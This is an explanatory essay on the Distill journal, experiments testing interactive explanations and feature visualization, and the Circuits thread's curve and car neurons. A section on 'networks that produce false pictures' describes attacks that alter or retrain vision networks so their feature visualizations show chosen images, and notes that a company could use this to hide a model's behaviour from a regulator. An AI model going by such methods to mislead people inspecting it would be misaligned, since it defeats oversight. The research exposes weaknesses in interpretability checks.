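The editors offered no survey of hiring committees to support this claim, and authors who did get credit for a *Distill* paper might disagree. But the editors had good reason to want their original theory to be true, and they had worked with more of the relevant authors than anyone else. Their judgment about effort is especially credible because they had spent 50 hours or more on some early articles, redesigning diagrams and reworking the prose. They compared this to writing a short article of their own.

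In their view, this help was the most valuable thing *Distill* did behind the scenes, but a journal was a bad way to provide it. A mentor should join a project early and choose people with similar interests, but editors worked with whoever submitted, often after the author had settled the article's basic structure. The editors then had to decide whether to reject the work of someone they had been encouraging for weeks, which both sides found hard.

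When the editing went very well, an editor who had spent tens of hours on an article had often done enough to deserve co-authorship, and some authors offered it. Accepting would have been fair, but it would have disqualified the editor from judging the article and added to the complaints about editors publishing in their own journal. The editors thought their own articles were among the good things about *Distill*, since few other people were experimenting with the format. But they held back several that they believed readers would have valued, to avoid looking corrupt.

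Several volunteers burned out, which the editors attributed partly to conflicting goals, such as supporting authors while judging them, and partly to standards they could never meet. They also found it hard to limit what they owed to people who submitted. By 2021 the review process had slowed until it resembled an ordinary journal's, and the editors doubted that it was worth authors' time. They chose not to hand *Distill* to somebody else because they felt protective of its odd character and feared that a mediocre version would discourage people from starting something better.

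For most articles they recommended self-publication, either on one-off websites or on a future *Distill*-style counterpart to arXiv, the server where machine learning researchers post their papers. The researcher David Ha had already self-published using the *Distill* template. A separate site for each article also keeps some of the neutrality of a journal, since no single author or company owns the page.

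The editors argued that authors who publish themselves get better feedback. An author who asks colleagues for comments wants them quickly, and the colleagues want to help someone they know, whereas a journal's reviewers are overworked and mostly there to accept or reject papers. This is probably true for well-connected researchers, but a student with no expert friends gets little from informal review. The editors listed feedback for such people among the benefits of journals, but suspected that journals provided it badly. They said they would like to find a better way, but did not have one ready.

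### Prospects for a successor

In 2025, Oderinwale noted that *Distill* still had no successor. Each article had needed a subject specialist, a visualization expert and a web developer, and the journal had never made its methods easy enough for others to copy. As remedies, Oderinwale suggested reusable interactive components, Wikipedia-style contributions from readers, and formal recognition from universities and funders.

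Reusable components look the most promising, because they reduce the effort directly. Anyone explaining gradient descent could embed Goh's figure instead of building another one. Components help less with a new finding, because none exist for it yet. Contributions from readers are less reliable. Oderinwale cites alphaXiv, a site for commenting on preprints, where most papers have no comments. Formal recognition might bring in some academics, but *Distill*'s editors tried a similar theory for four years and abandoned it.

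Money might have helped more than any of these. At 20 to 80 hours each, the 12 papers of August 2018 come to 240 to 960 hours of mentoring. A full-time employee works about 1,800 hours a year, so one paid editor could have done it all in about six months or less. This estimate leaves out help with papers the journal never published and the ordinary work of running reviews, but it suggests that the total was never enormous, though it was too much for a handful of researchers to do in their evenings.

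The benefit to readers could easily justify such a salary. Suppose an article takes its authors 100 hours and its editors 50, and 20,000 people read it. If it saves each reader 27 seconds, it saves as much time in total as it took to produce.

Some people who want to see the experiment repeated have suggested having at least two full-time editors, who would also train others. These editors would be hard to find, because anyone with the necessary mix of scientific knowledge, visual taste and patience could also be doing research, and most such people prefer to. Anthropic's Transformer Circuits thread avoids this problem by having paid researchers write about their own team's work. The thread has lasted longer than *Distill* did, but it isn't a neutral venue, and outsiders can't submit to it.

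### Do readers learn more from interactive articles?

*Distill*'s editors assumed that interactive figures help people understand. In 2020, the journal published a review that tested this assumption against research on education, visualization and journalism, drawing on more than sixty interactive articles. Fred Hohman, a co-author, told the journalism site Storybench, in *Behind the Scenes Interviews*, that the techniques produce "a moderate boost in information retention" compared with just reading.

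That may be right, but much of the research behind it concerns individual techniques, such as quizzes or splitting material into segments, and few studies directly tested whole articles. *Authoring and Publishing Interactive Articles*, the doctoral thesis of Hohman's co-author Matthew Conlen, explains that these articles are costly to make and that authors get little guidance on design, partly because nobody has good evidence of how readers use them in real life. The *New York Times* found that only a fraction of its readers used the interactive parts of a story, which limits how much those parts can teach.

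The 90-person experiment by Cho and colleagues, which set their transformer tool against a blog and a video, is one of the better direct tests. They recruited people online who knew little about AI but wanted to learn, and assigned them to the three formats at random. Participants had up to 45 minutes with the material and then took a closed-book quiz of seven questions. The 30 people in the tool's group got 73.3 percent of answers right, or about 5.1 out of 7, and the p-value was 0.021 for the comparison with each of the other groups. (A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the formats were really equally good.)

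The result is encouraging but not very secure. Cho and colleagues tested only whether their tool was better. A test that also allowed for it being worse would roughly double the p-values to 0.042, just under the usual limit of 0.05. They also excluded 38 of the original 128 participants, mostly for not paying attention. They did this after people had used the material, so the three groups may no longer have been alike, and the findings apply mainly to people who engage with the tool rather than to casual visitors. Participants took the quiz immediately afterwards, so it didn't measure how much they remembered a week later.

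People who watched the video rated their own understanding about as highly as those who used the tool, but they did worse on the quiz. Cho and colleagues suggest that a smooth narrative can create an illusion of understanding, which is the danger Nguyen described in connection with clarity. An interactive figure may protect against this because it lets readers make a prediction and be wrong. In Cho and colleagues' preliminary study, 74 percent of 145 participants preferred an earlier version of the tool to a blog post. They could have preferred it just because it was more fun, which is why it matters to measure learning directly.

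An earlier pair of experiments found no advantage. *Why Change My Design* (Lo, Cao and colleagues, 2023) compared five kinds of explanation for teaching people to recognize misleading charts, such as bar charts whose axis doesn't start at zero. One kind followed Victor's idea and let readers change a chart's settings and see the result. In the first experiment, 125 people tried to spot misleading charts before and after reading. They improved, but no kind of explanation did significantly better than the others. In the second, another 125 people decided whether to accept corrections to a chart. They accepted more than 60 percent, again with no significant differences between the explanations.

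The interactive version may still have helped. Dividing 125 people equally among five explanations leaves 25 in each group, and comparing groups that small reliably detects only a large effect, of roughly 0.8 standard deviations. The study could easily have missed a moderate boost of the kind Hohman described. The advantage that Cho and colleagues found with groups of 30 may be an overestimate, because small studies tend to reach significance only when chance has made an effect look bigger.

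The subject matter may also explain the difference. A reader can see what is wrong with a misleading bar chart from a corrected version printed next to it, but a transformer's behavior depends on settings that interact, and a single picture shows only one combination. Cho and colleagues found some support for this explanation. People did relatively badly on the one learning objective for which the tool had no dedicated interactive elements, although that question may have been harder. Goh's momentum figures are much more like the transformer case, so it is reasonable to expect interactivity to help there. But both experiments tested beginners on established knowledge, and there is still no comparable test of whether interactive figures help researchers understand a new result.

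### Interactive explanations made by AI

If effort and rare skills were the obstacle, language models should remove part of it, since they can write the code for a web page with working sliders in minutes. That covers much of the work for which *Distill* needed a web developer. In *Evaluating Interactivity*, Wang, Wang and Wen (2026) studied 2,497 interactive explanations that six language models generated on 127 computer science topics.

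Their method represents each explanation as a map of the states a learner can reach and the actions that lead from one to another. In a demonstration of a sorting algorithm, the states might be "list unsorted", "comparing two items" and "list sorted". A language model extracts this map from the page's code, and a program scores it against a reference map of how the interaction should work. Forty percent of the score depends on the structure, including the number of states and transitions. If a page has four states and the reference has six, it gets 1 − 2/6, or 0.67, for the number of states. Another 40 percent depends on whether the labels mean similar things, and the last 20 percent on whether the two maps match exactly in form.

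The best of the six models, GPT-5 Mini, scored 79 percent overall, but only 33 percent on the exact match. A common fault was that pages worked but taught badly. GPT-4o mini often produced interfaces with working buttons and sliders that didn't make clear what state the demonstration was in or what an action would do. The older GPT-3.5 Turbo, though weaker at programming, did better on this measure. Ordinary software tests did not catch the problem. Explanations that passed more of these tests tended to get lower ratings from people (a correlation of −0.60 for interactivity), apparently because the tests broke on richer designs.

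Wang and colleagues compared their scores with ratings that people with computer science training gave to 166 explanations. For interactivity, the correlation was 0.73, clearly better than the 0.53 they got by having a model judge screenshots. The correlation for their own scores fell to 0.21, too low to distinguish from chance, on a separate set they had built to contain misleading surface features, such as attractive pages with poor interaction. An author would most want an automatic check for those pages. A language model also produced many of the reference maps, with human checking, so a high score partly reflects similarity between two models' criteria for good teaching.

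All six models were old or small by late 2026, and newer ones would almost certainly write better pages. The more lasting limitation is that the scores don't measure whether the content is correct or whether anyone learns from it. They cover part of the communication section of *Distill*'s worksheet but leave out scientific integrity.

When code is easy to write, more of the work lies in decisions that require understanding the subject. In Goh's example, someone had to realize that the error should be split by direction before a slider could show anything interesting. A language model might suggest that split for a topic as well known as momentum, but when only one team has seen a finding, that team has to decide what readers should be able to change and what they should notice when they do.

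Interactive figures are also spreading beyond machine learning. *Scientific papers enter a new dimension with interactive data figures* (Sandle, 2026) reports on a team at the University of Arizona that is replacing static figures with ones that let readers explore complex experimental data. As more authors use AI to build these figures, somebody will need to check that they compute what they appear to, because a slider moves just as smoothly when the formula behind it is wrong. The simplest safeguard is to try settings where the answer is known. In a copy of Goh's gradient descent figure, for example, a step size of 2.1 should make the distance in the steepest direction grow by 10 percent a step while the distances in the other two directions shrink.

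## Feature visualization and the experiments that tested it

A feature visualization is an image that a program synthesizes to make a chosen part of a network respond strongly. Dumitru Erhan and colleagues introduced the idea in 2009, but images made by the plain method look noisy. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert's *Feature Visualization*, published in *Distill* in November 2017, explained how to make clearer ones and included pictures for every channel of InceptionV1, also called GoogLeNet. A channel is one detector, applied at every position in the image. Experiments between 2020 and 2023 found that people do learn something about a network from such pictures, but that they usually learn at least as much from ordinary photographs.

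### Making a picture from noise

The simplest way to learn what a neuron detects is to search a dataset for the photographs that activate it most. But photographs contain many things at once. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) gives the example of a feather detector, whose top photographs would probably show birds. A viewer couldn't tell whether the neuron was responding to the feathers, the beaks, the claws or the sky. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert wanted pictures that contained only what makes the neuron fire.

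Their program starts from random noise. It calculates how a small change to each pixel would affect the neuron's activation, changes all the pixels slightly in the direction that raises it, and repeats this thousands of times. In general form, the goal is the image

x* = argmax [a(x) − λR(x)].

Here a(x) is the activation on image x, R(x) is a penalty that grows as the image looks less natural, and λ sets how much the penalty counts. "Argmax" means the image that makes the quantity in brackets as large as possible. Without the penalty, each step is the one given in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025):

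x ← x + η ∂a/∂x,

where η is the step size and ∂a/∂x is the gradient, a list of how fast the activation changes with each pixel.

For example, suppose a neuron sees only two pixels, each between 0 (black) and 1 (white), and its activation is the right pixel minus the left. Both pixels start at 0.5, so the activation is 0. The gradient is +1 for the right pixel and −1 for the left. With a step size of 0.1, each step makes the right pixel 0.1 lighter and the left pixel 0.1 darker. After five steps, the activation is 1 and the program has drawn the edge that the neuron detects, with black on the left and white on the right.

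The result depends on which part of the network the program tries to activate:

| Target | What the picture shows |
|---|---|
| One neuron at one position | The pattern it detects, in that spot |
| A channel | The same pattern repeated across the image |
| A whole layer | A mixture of whatever the layer responds to, as in Google's DeepDream images |
| The score for an output class | Typical parts of that kind of object |

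Most of the pictures in *Feature Visualization* visualize channels. For output classes, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert got better pictures by raising the network's raw score for a class than by raising its probability, perhaps because optimization can raise the probability of "dog" just by lowering the other classes' scores.

### Keeping the picture natural

Following the gradient alone doesn't work with a real network, because the image fills with fine, meaningless patterns that activate the neuron strongly but never occur in photographs. These patterns seem closely related to adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to fool a network. They arise partly because many layers shrink the image as they process it, which leaves a checkerboard pattern in the gradient.

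Researchers suppress these patterns with regularization, which pushes the image to look more natural. Two mild methods are to penalize differences between neighboring pixels and to blur the image at every step. *Application of Sensitivity Analysis Methods for Studying Neural Network Models* (2025) describes both. These methods remove noise but also weaken real edges. In the two-pixel example, if R is the squared difference between the pixels and λ is 1, the best difference is 0.5 instead of 1, so the program draws dark gray next to light gray.

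Another method is to shift, resize and rotate the image slightly before each step. A pattern then survives only if it still activates the neuron after these changes, and fine noise usually doesn't. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert shifted their images by up to 16 pixels, resized them by up to 5 percent, rotated them by up to 5 degrees, and then shifted them again by up to 8 pixels.

The strongest method uses a second network trained to generate realistic images. Its pictures look the most like photographs, but viewers can't tell which details come from the network under study and which from the generator. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert didn't use a generator for this reason.

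The main technical contribution of "Feature Visualization" was to change how the program searches for an image. Instead of adjusting pixels one by one, the program adjusts waves of different widths that add up to the image, scaled so that the finest waves don't dominate. It also separates colors that usually vary together. The local maxima stay the same, but the program takes a different route and may reach a different one. After 2,560 steps the pictures looked much better, though it was unclear whether the change only made the search faster or also steered it towards more natural images.

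One picture can still mislead. For one channel, the basic method drew eyes and downward curves, which suggested a detector for the tops of dogs' heads. To check, the authors made several pictures at once and rewarded the program for making them differ. For each picture they computed a table, G, of how strongly each pair of channels fires in the same places. They then added this diversity term to the objective:

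C = −Σ cosine(G_a, G_b), summed over all pairs of pictures a and b.

The cosine is 1 when two tables have the same proportions, so the term penalizes pictures with similar textures. Some of the new pictures had no eyes, and one had upward curves. The channel seemed to respond mainly to fur, and photographs supported this, including one of a spoon with a texture and color like dog fur. However, "Feature Visualization" warns that the pressure to differ can itself add irrelevant details, including eyes.

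### Turning pictures into interfaces

The 2017 pictures did not show how neurons "connect to what the network does in practice", as Google's announcement of *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018) put it. That second *Distill* article, by Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues, used the pictures as labels in interactive diagrams.

"The Building Blocks of Interpretability" begins with a "semantic dictionary." A network's response to a photograph is normally a list of numbered channels and their activations. The dictionary replaces each channel number with the channel's picture and sorts the list by activation, so a reader sees a floppy ear or a dog's snout. The paper uses pictures rather than words because InceptionV1 has several floppy-ear detectors, which seem to respond to slightly different lengths and degrees of droopiness.

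The diagrams also show attribution, an estimate of how much each channel contributed to the output. It is the channel's activation multiplied by the rate at which the score for a class rises with that activation. If the floppy-ear channel has an activation of 4 and the rate for "Labrador retriever" is 0.5, it contributes 2 points. A channel with an activation of 10 and a rate of 0.01 contributes only 0.1, although it fires more strongly. Readers can hover over a channel to see where in the photograph it fired, or click to trace it to channels in other layers. An ordinary saliency map is a heatmap of the pixels that mattered and doesn't show which concept the network detected there.

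Even a few hundred channels are too many to read, so another diagram combines channels that fire together into a handful of groups. The program has to compute new groups for each photograph.

All of these diagrams use the pictures as labels, so if the "floppy ear" picture is wrong, every explanation that relies on it is wrong too. Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues called their interfaces speculative and said they chose InceptionV1 because its neurons seemed unusually meaningful. They reported checking their interpretations against varied pictures and against inputs that activated a neuron to different degrees, but did not test whether readers drew correct conclusions.

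### Testing the pictures on people

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) ran such a test in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. Participants saw images that activated one channel of InceptionV1 as strongly as possible, and others that activated it as weakly as possible. They then chose which of two new photographs activated the channel strongly. Guessing would be correct 50 percent of the time.

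In the first experiment, ten people got 82 percent right with synthetic examples and 92 percent with photographs. With no examples, they did little better than chance. If they guessed whenever they didn't know, they knew 64 percent of the answers with synthetic examples and 84 percent with photographs. Their correct answers were also about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs.

In a second experiment, 23 people scored 72 percent with synthetic pictures and 91 percent with photographs in the same format. The ten-point drop for synthetic pictures from the first experiment suggests that the size of the gap is uncertain, but photographs did better in every format. People who knew about image networks did no better than people who didn't. People did only slightly better on channels the researchers had picked as easy to interpret than on random ones, and the difference wasn't statistically significant.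 This is some evidence that published examples aren't wildly unrepresentative, though ten people is a small sample for ruling out a difference.

The test images were photographs, which may seem to give photographs an unfair advantage over synthetic pictures. Borowski and colleagues reply that interpretability is mainly meant to explain how networks handle natural images. That is reasonable, but someone could pass this test using things that merely accompany the feature, such as a blue sky behind feathers. The argument for synthetic pictures was that they separate what causes the response from what merely appears alongside it.

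In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested that claim directly. They made two copies of a photograph that strongly activates a channel and covered a different part of each with a square in the average color of the area beneath it. Participants were asked to choose the copy that activated the channel more. For example, someone who knows that a channel detects dogs' eyes should choose the copy where the eyes are still visible.

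The experiment assigned 50 online participants to each of five conditions. Those shown synthetic pictures got about 67 percent right, and those shown no examples got 60 percent. Participants shown photographs, a mixture of photographs and synthetic pictures, or photographs blurred everywhere except the crucial patch got 66 to 67 percent. A participant who always chose the copy that left the main object uncovered would have scored 63 percent without seeing any examples. Two of the researchers took the test and scored only 1 to 6 percentage points higher than the online participants.

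So synthetic pictures had no detectable advantage for the purpose their makers recommended. But this task may be poor at distinguishing helpful examples from very helpful ones. The blurred photographs made the answer almost obvious, yet they didn't raise scores either. In some trials the two squares had similar effects on the channel, so even someone who understood the channel perfectly might have had to guess.

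Both experiments used InceptionV1. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel repeated the first task with nine networks, 767 units and more than 1,900 participants, and found that larger models were not easier to interpret. The networks ranged from 6.8 million to 89 million parameters, and their training sets from about a million images to 400 million. With photographs, participants got roughly 80 percent right for every network. For every network on which the researchers tried synthetic pictures, participants did worse with them than with photographs.

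The researchers left vision transformers out of the synthetic condition because they found no reliable method for generating the pictures. They also had to adjust the number of steps and the diversity setting for each unit, since the usual values suited InceptionV1 but worked badly elsewhere. Some of the disadvantage of synthetic pictures may therefore come from poor settings rather than from feature visualization itself. A version of one network trained to resist adversarial examples gave significantly better results with synthetic pictures than the ordinary version did, though still worse than with photographs.

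Accuracy was much lower when the researchers made the task slightly harder by replacing the photographs that activated a unit most and least with ones just inside the top and bottom 1 percent. With synthetic pictures, it fell almost to chance. In a dataset of a million photographs, about 10,000 activate a unit more strongly than one at the edge of the top 1 percent, so a person may understand the images that activate a unit most strongly without being able to predict its response to most others.

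People's confidence was also a poor guide to whether their answers were correct when they saw synthetic pictures. Confident answers were more often correct for almost all the networks when people saw photographs, but for two networks at most when they saw synthetic pictures. This is a problem for anyone who judges a feature visualization by how clear it feels.

### Networks that produce false pictures

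In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) showed that a network's visualizations can be unrelated to how it processes photographs. They took one unit that responds to feathers and another that responds to donuts, and built a third that behaves like the feather unit on photographs but whose visualization shows donuts.

Their method relies on a small classifier, E, which outputs 1 for a photograph and 0 for a synthetic image. This is an easy distinction, because feature visualization starts from noise and never passes through anything that looks like a photograph. With a large constant k, the new circuit amounts to

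B = max(0, D − kE)

C = max(0, F − k(1 − E))

A = B + C.

Suppose k is 100. On a photograph of a feather, E is 1, F might be 8 and D might be 0. Then B is 0 and C is 8, so A responds as F does. While a program is optimizing an image, E is 0. If D is 5 and F is 8, then B is 5 and C is 0, so the program can raise A only by making the image look more like a donut.

Geirhos and colleagues altered InceptionV1 so that feature visualizations for the whole last layer showed other units' pictures or the Mona Lisa. The network's accuracy on photographs fell only from 69.1 to 68.7 percent. In another network, they manipulated the visualizations without a classifier by adding components that stay inactive unless a unit's activation exceeds anything a photograph produces, which synthetic images easily do. All 512 units in a layer then gave nearly identical pictures, and accuracy didn't change.

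*Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots* (2024) describes a separate attack that retrains the network without adding new parts to it. The retraining is meant to change the network's behavior only on images that the optimizing program is likely to pass through, so that the program ends up at a picture the attacker has chosen. The proof that the attack works covers only feature visualization without regularization, but in experiments the attack also worked on regularized versions.

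These attacks require control of the network, so they matter most when the people checking a model don't trust those who built it. A company could hide a model's behavior from a regulator that relied on feature visualizations. Researchers who study a network they trained themselves don't face this deliberate deception, but Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues had warned in 2018 that training a model to look right in an interface could lead to the model "fooling us".

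Geirhos and colleagues also tested an unaltered InceptionV1. If a synthetic picture for "cat" explains how the network recognizes cats, it should activate roughly the same units as photographs of cats. They scored this similarity on a scale where 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes and 1 is the similarity between photographs of the same class. The synthetic pictures scored close to 0 in the first two-thirds of the layers, and the score rose only in the last third.

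This result is a serious problem for pictures of whole classes. It is weaker evidence about pictures of curve or fur detectors in the middle of the network, because the researchers tested only the last layer, where they knew what each unit was supposed to detect. Some mismatch is also expected, since a picture that isolates one feature should differ from a photograph in many other ways. But Geirhos and colleagues argue that a good picture of a cat should at least share with a photograph the object parts that later middle layers detect, and the pictures they tested mostly did not.

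### What a maximum can't reveal

Their last argument is mathematical. A feature visualization finds, at best, the inputs where a function is highest and lowest. Suppose two units each take a single number between 0 and 1, and both respond with 0 at an input of 0 and with 1 at an input of 1. The first stays near 0 until the input almost reaches 1, while the second jumps to nearly 1 as soon as the input leaves 0. At an input of 0.5, the first gives about 0 and the second about 1. Because their highest and lowest points are the same, any single prediction made from those points must be wrong by about half the range or more for at least one of the units.

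Geirhos and colleagues proved that this problem applies to neural networks in general. Someone who knows only a unit's extreme inputs and their values can't be sure of predicting its response to a new input better than by always guessing the midpoint between those values. They can't even be sure of telling whether the response will be closer to the maximum or the minimum. This is true even if they know that the unit computes a weighted sum of its pixels, because the maximizing image has the brightest possible pixel wherever a weight is positive, and so shows the sign of each weight but not its size. Reliable prediction is guaranteed only for very simple functions, such as a straight line with one input.

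The theorem shows that the pictures can't be guaranteed to determine an arbitrary function, but this doesn't make them useless on the networks people train. Participants who got 82 percent right were learning something from the pictures. Top-activating photographs wouldn't determine an arbitrary function either, and Geirhos and colleagues note that attackers can manipulate those too.

### Using the pictures to form hypotheses

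Defenders of feature visualization never recommended relying on one picture. *Feature Visualization* warned that the method alone would "never give a completely satisfactory understanding", and it showed diverse synthetic pictures next to photographs. In the 2021 experiment, showing both kinds together neither helped nor hurt compared with showing photographs alone. A synthetic picture may still help a researcher notice that photographs of dogs and of a spoon share a texture.

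Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues also argued that a feature doesn't have to be a flawless detector to be a useful idea. On this view, the researcher forms a hypothesis from the picture and then tests it. Geirhos and colleagues agree that the pictures are useful for exploring a network but object to using them as confirmation.

The experiments on people fit this division of labor, because they measured whether a person who looks at a few examples can predict one unit's response. Photographs work as well as or better than synthetic pictures for that task. An expert exploring a network, by contrast, may study hundreds of units over months, compare the pictures with the weights that connect the units, as in circuit diagrams, and abandon ideas that fail. Borowski and colleagues acknowledge that their task can't measure how much the pictures help with other purposes, such as comparing networks.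 Their expert participants had no advantage, but the task gave them little chance to use their expertise. A fairer test would give two groups of researchers the same unfamiliar network, show synthetic pictures to only one group, and count how many of each group's claims hold up when tested by intervening on the network.

Researchers have begun to automate the checking of neuron descriptions. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) uses an image generator such as Stable Diffusion to produce many images from a proposed description, then measures how often the neuron fires on them. If a neuron supposedly detects striped fur and fires on 45 of 50 such images, its activation rate is 90 percent. A low rate is good evidence against the description, but a high rate is weaker evidence for it, because a neuron that detects any stripes would also fire on these images.

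### Newer methods and tests on brains

The 2017 recipe works badly on modern networks, which is one reason to retest the method. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with MAgnitude Constrained Optimization* (Fel, Boissin and colleagues, 2023) introduced MACO, which treats an image as a sum of waves, fixes each wave's strength to its value in a typical photograph, and changes only the waves' positions. In the paper's study with human participants, a vision transformer was still harder to interpret than two older kinds of network.

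Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025), in *VITAL*, replaced maximizing activation with matching the activations of real images. Their program collects real images that activate a neuron strongly and records the distribution of activations they produce in earlier layers. It then adjusts a synthetic image until its activations are distributed similarly. A pattern repeated fifty times produces far too many high activations, so the program avoids it. To keep out background such as grass, the program also weights each activation by its estimated relevance to the neuron.

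As one test, they asked CLIP, a separate model that matches images with text, to name the class in each picture. The table gives the percentage it got right for pictures from two networks:

| Pictures | ResNet50 | Vision transformer (ViT-L-16) |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 method | 6.7 | 1.7 |
| MACO | 12.9 | 3.9 |
| VITAL | 66.6 | 68.2 |
| Real photographs | 69.1 | 64.8 |

VITAL makes feature visualizations much more recognizable, but not necessarily more faithful. It copies statistics from real images, which moves it back towards the dataset examples that Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert wanted to improve on, and it depends on the relevance weights to remove misleading background.

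Görgün and colleagues also recruited 58 people, who preferred VITAL's pictures to those of older methods in three tasks. In one task, people judged how well a picture of a neuron matched the real images that activate it most, which is close to what VITAL optimizes. In a better test, people described a picture of an output class without any hints, and their descriptions were clearly closer to the correct class when VITAL had made the picture. But the tasks compared synthetic methods only with one another, so they don't show whether VITAL's pictures would beat photographs in Borowski and colleagues' test.

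Neuroscientists have also tried the technique on the human brain, which nobody can rewire to produce misleading images. For *Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization* (2025), researchers trained a model to predict brain activity from images, synthesized images that should activate particular regions, and showed some of them to people in a brain scanner. The images reliably activated the targeted regions. This is stronger evidence than an image's appearance, because the response was measured in the brain rather than in the model used to make the image.

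Bladon and Bent (2026), in *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, applied the method to another model of the brain. The patterns in their images grew larger and more complex from the first visual area to the fourth, as neuroscientists would expect. But for a region that responds to faces, the model predicted a response about four times as strong to the synthetic images as to a photograph of a face. Bladon and Bent interpret these images as adversarial ones that overstimulate the model rather than as typical faces. A brain scan could show whether a real brain responds as strongly as the model predicts.

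## The Circuits thread and its car-and-cat neuron, 2020 to 2026

Feature visualizations suggest what a neuron detects, but not how the network computes it. In March 2020, Olah's team at OpenAI began addressing that question in *Distill*'s Circuits thread, a set of short linked articles on InceptionV1. The journal invited critical comments from outside experts, and anyone could join the discussion in its chat workspace. The workspace had more than 300 members when *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) came out and more than 600 by the time of its sequel, *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021).

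Those two articles make an unusually thorough case about a handful of neurons. The thread also introduced a picture of a car feature spreading into dog neurons, which had far less supporting evidence and probably more influence. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, who had found that circuit with Olah, wrote that they had misread it.

### Three claims about neural networks

*Zoom In*, the opening essay, compares interpretability to early microscopy. Robert Hooke's drawings of cells were a qualitative result, and they still helped to start a new field. Olah and colleagues hoped that close study of neurons and weights could do the same, and set out three claims:

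1. Features are the basic units of neural networks. They correspond to directions, and researchers can study them rigorously.
2. Weights connect features into circuits, which researchers can also study rigorously.
3. Similar features and circuits form in different networks trained on different tasks.

They called these claims speculative, but thought a strong claim was worth stating even if it might be false. Their example was the biologist Theodor Schwann, who made three claims about cells in 1839. Two survive in modern biology, but the third, that cells form rather like crystals, was badly wrong.

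The claim that features recur across networks had the least support. The team had found curve detectors in several networks, including AlexNet and VGG19, but described this evidence as anecdotal. If the claim is false, researchers can learn much less about other networks from a long study of InceptionV1.

### Ten neurons that detect curves

The team chose curves as a test case partly because they are convenient. Artificial curves are easy to draw, and the neurons are only a few layers from the input, so researchers can trace every connection back to the pixels. Most researchers already accepted that networks detect edges, and a curve is only a little more complicated. *Zoom In* lists seven kinds of evidence that the neurons really do detect curves:

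| Evidence | Result |
|---|---|
| Images synthesized to activate the neurons | Reliably curves |
| Photographs | Curves at the expected angle gave the strongest activations, and flatter or tilted ones gave weaker activations |
| Drawings of artificial curves | The neurons fired only near the expected angle |
| Rotated photographs | As one neuron stopped firing, the neuron for the next angle started |
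| Weights from earlier layers | They form a readable method for detecting curves |
| Later neurons that use the output | They detect circles, spirals and curved surfaces |
| Weights set by hand | The handmade neurons responded much like the real ones |

These kinds of evidence make up for one another's weaknesses. Many of the photographs that most strongly activated neuron 3b:379 showed clocks, so someone who saw only photographs might have taken it for a clock detector. But a drawing of a plain curve could raise its activation 24 standard deviations above the average. Drawings can't show what a neuron usually responds to, so Cammarata also sorted more than 800 photographs by hand according to whether they contained a suitable curve, without seeing the activations.

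Strong activations matched the curves well but were rare. The neuron fired in only 11 percent of cases, mostly weakly, and many of the weak responses came from images that Cammarata had labeled as having no curve. *Curve Detectors* therefore weights each response by its strength. For example, if a neuron responds 90 times with strength 1 and 10 times with strength 10, the strong responses make up 10 percent of the responses but 53 percent of the total output (100 of 190 units). By this measure, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55 percent of the output of 3b:379.

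The article attributes the rest to labeling errors and noisy images. After labeling hundreds of curves, Cammarata had started to see afterimages and could no longer trust himself to spot faint curves. A visualization of what had excited the neuron then revealed curves he had missed. This explanation is plausible, but it uses the theory to correct the labels that were supposed to test it. The drawings are stronger evidence because the researchers knew exactly which curve each one contained.

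The most original evidence was a picture of the weights. A five-by-five grid of weights connects an earlier curve detector to a later one. Each weight sets how much the later neuron's activation changes when the earlier detector fires at that position. When Olah and colleagues drew the positive and negative weights in different colors, the positive ones formed an arc.

Suppose the five weights along the arc are each 1 and the other 20 are each −0.2. If the earlier detector fires with strength 1 at the five positions on the arc, the total is 5. If it fires at five other positions, the total is −1, which the network changes to zero. The later neuron therefore responds when small pieces of curve line up to make a larger one. Printing the 25 weights in a row would give the same information, but hardly anyone would notice the arc.

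The picture also leads to testable predictions. A detector for a different angle should have a rotated arc, and Olah and colleagues found that it does. Someone who understands the method should be able to build a curve detector without any training, and the team did so for *Curve Circuits*. Their handmade neurons approximated the real ones across a range of angles and sizes. This is very good evidence, though the picture leaves out many smaller weights that the team didn't understand, and the drawings showed that tiny changes to a curve could alter the activations dramatically.

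The team expected to spend a week on the curve neurons but spent months. They argued that researchers can usually grasp the basics of a neuron much faster by looking at a few synthetic images and photographs. This was true of the curve neurons, where the first impression turned out to be right, but that example doesn't show how often first impressions of neurons are wrong.

### The cat-and-car neuron and the car circuit

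One of the two car examples in *Zoom In* is a polysemantic neuron, 4e:55, that responds to cats and car fronts. Olah and colleagues argued that it was not detecting "some subtle shared feature", because the synthetic images generated for it contained cat eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts.

The other is a circuit in InceptionV1. One layer has a neuron that detects cars, and in the next layer the car feature is spread over several neurons that seem mainly to detect dogs. Because the network already had a clean car detector before mixing it with something else, Olah and colleagues concluded that the mixing was in some sense deliberate, and they used it as their example of superposition. Superposition could let a network use far fewer neurons, because a layer of *n* neurons has only *n* perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially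 with *n*.

A network can store features this way only if a later neuron can separate them again. Suppose neuron A activates at 1 for dogs and for cars, and neuron B at 1 for dogs only. A later neuron with a weight of +1 from A and −1 from B would respond to cars alone. Olah and colleagues described how the car feature went into the dog neurons and wrote that a later layer could recover what it needed, but they didn't show a neuron doing it.

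The case for superposition in InceptionV1 was therefore much weaker than the case for curve detectors. It consisted of one circuit and a good reason why a network might work that way.

### The pentagon in "Toy Models of Superposition"

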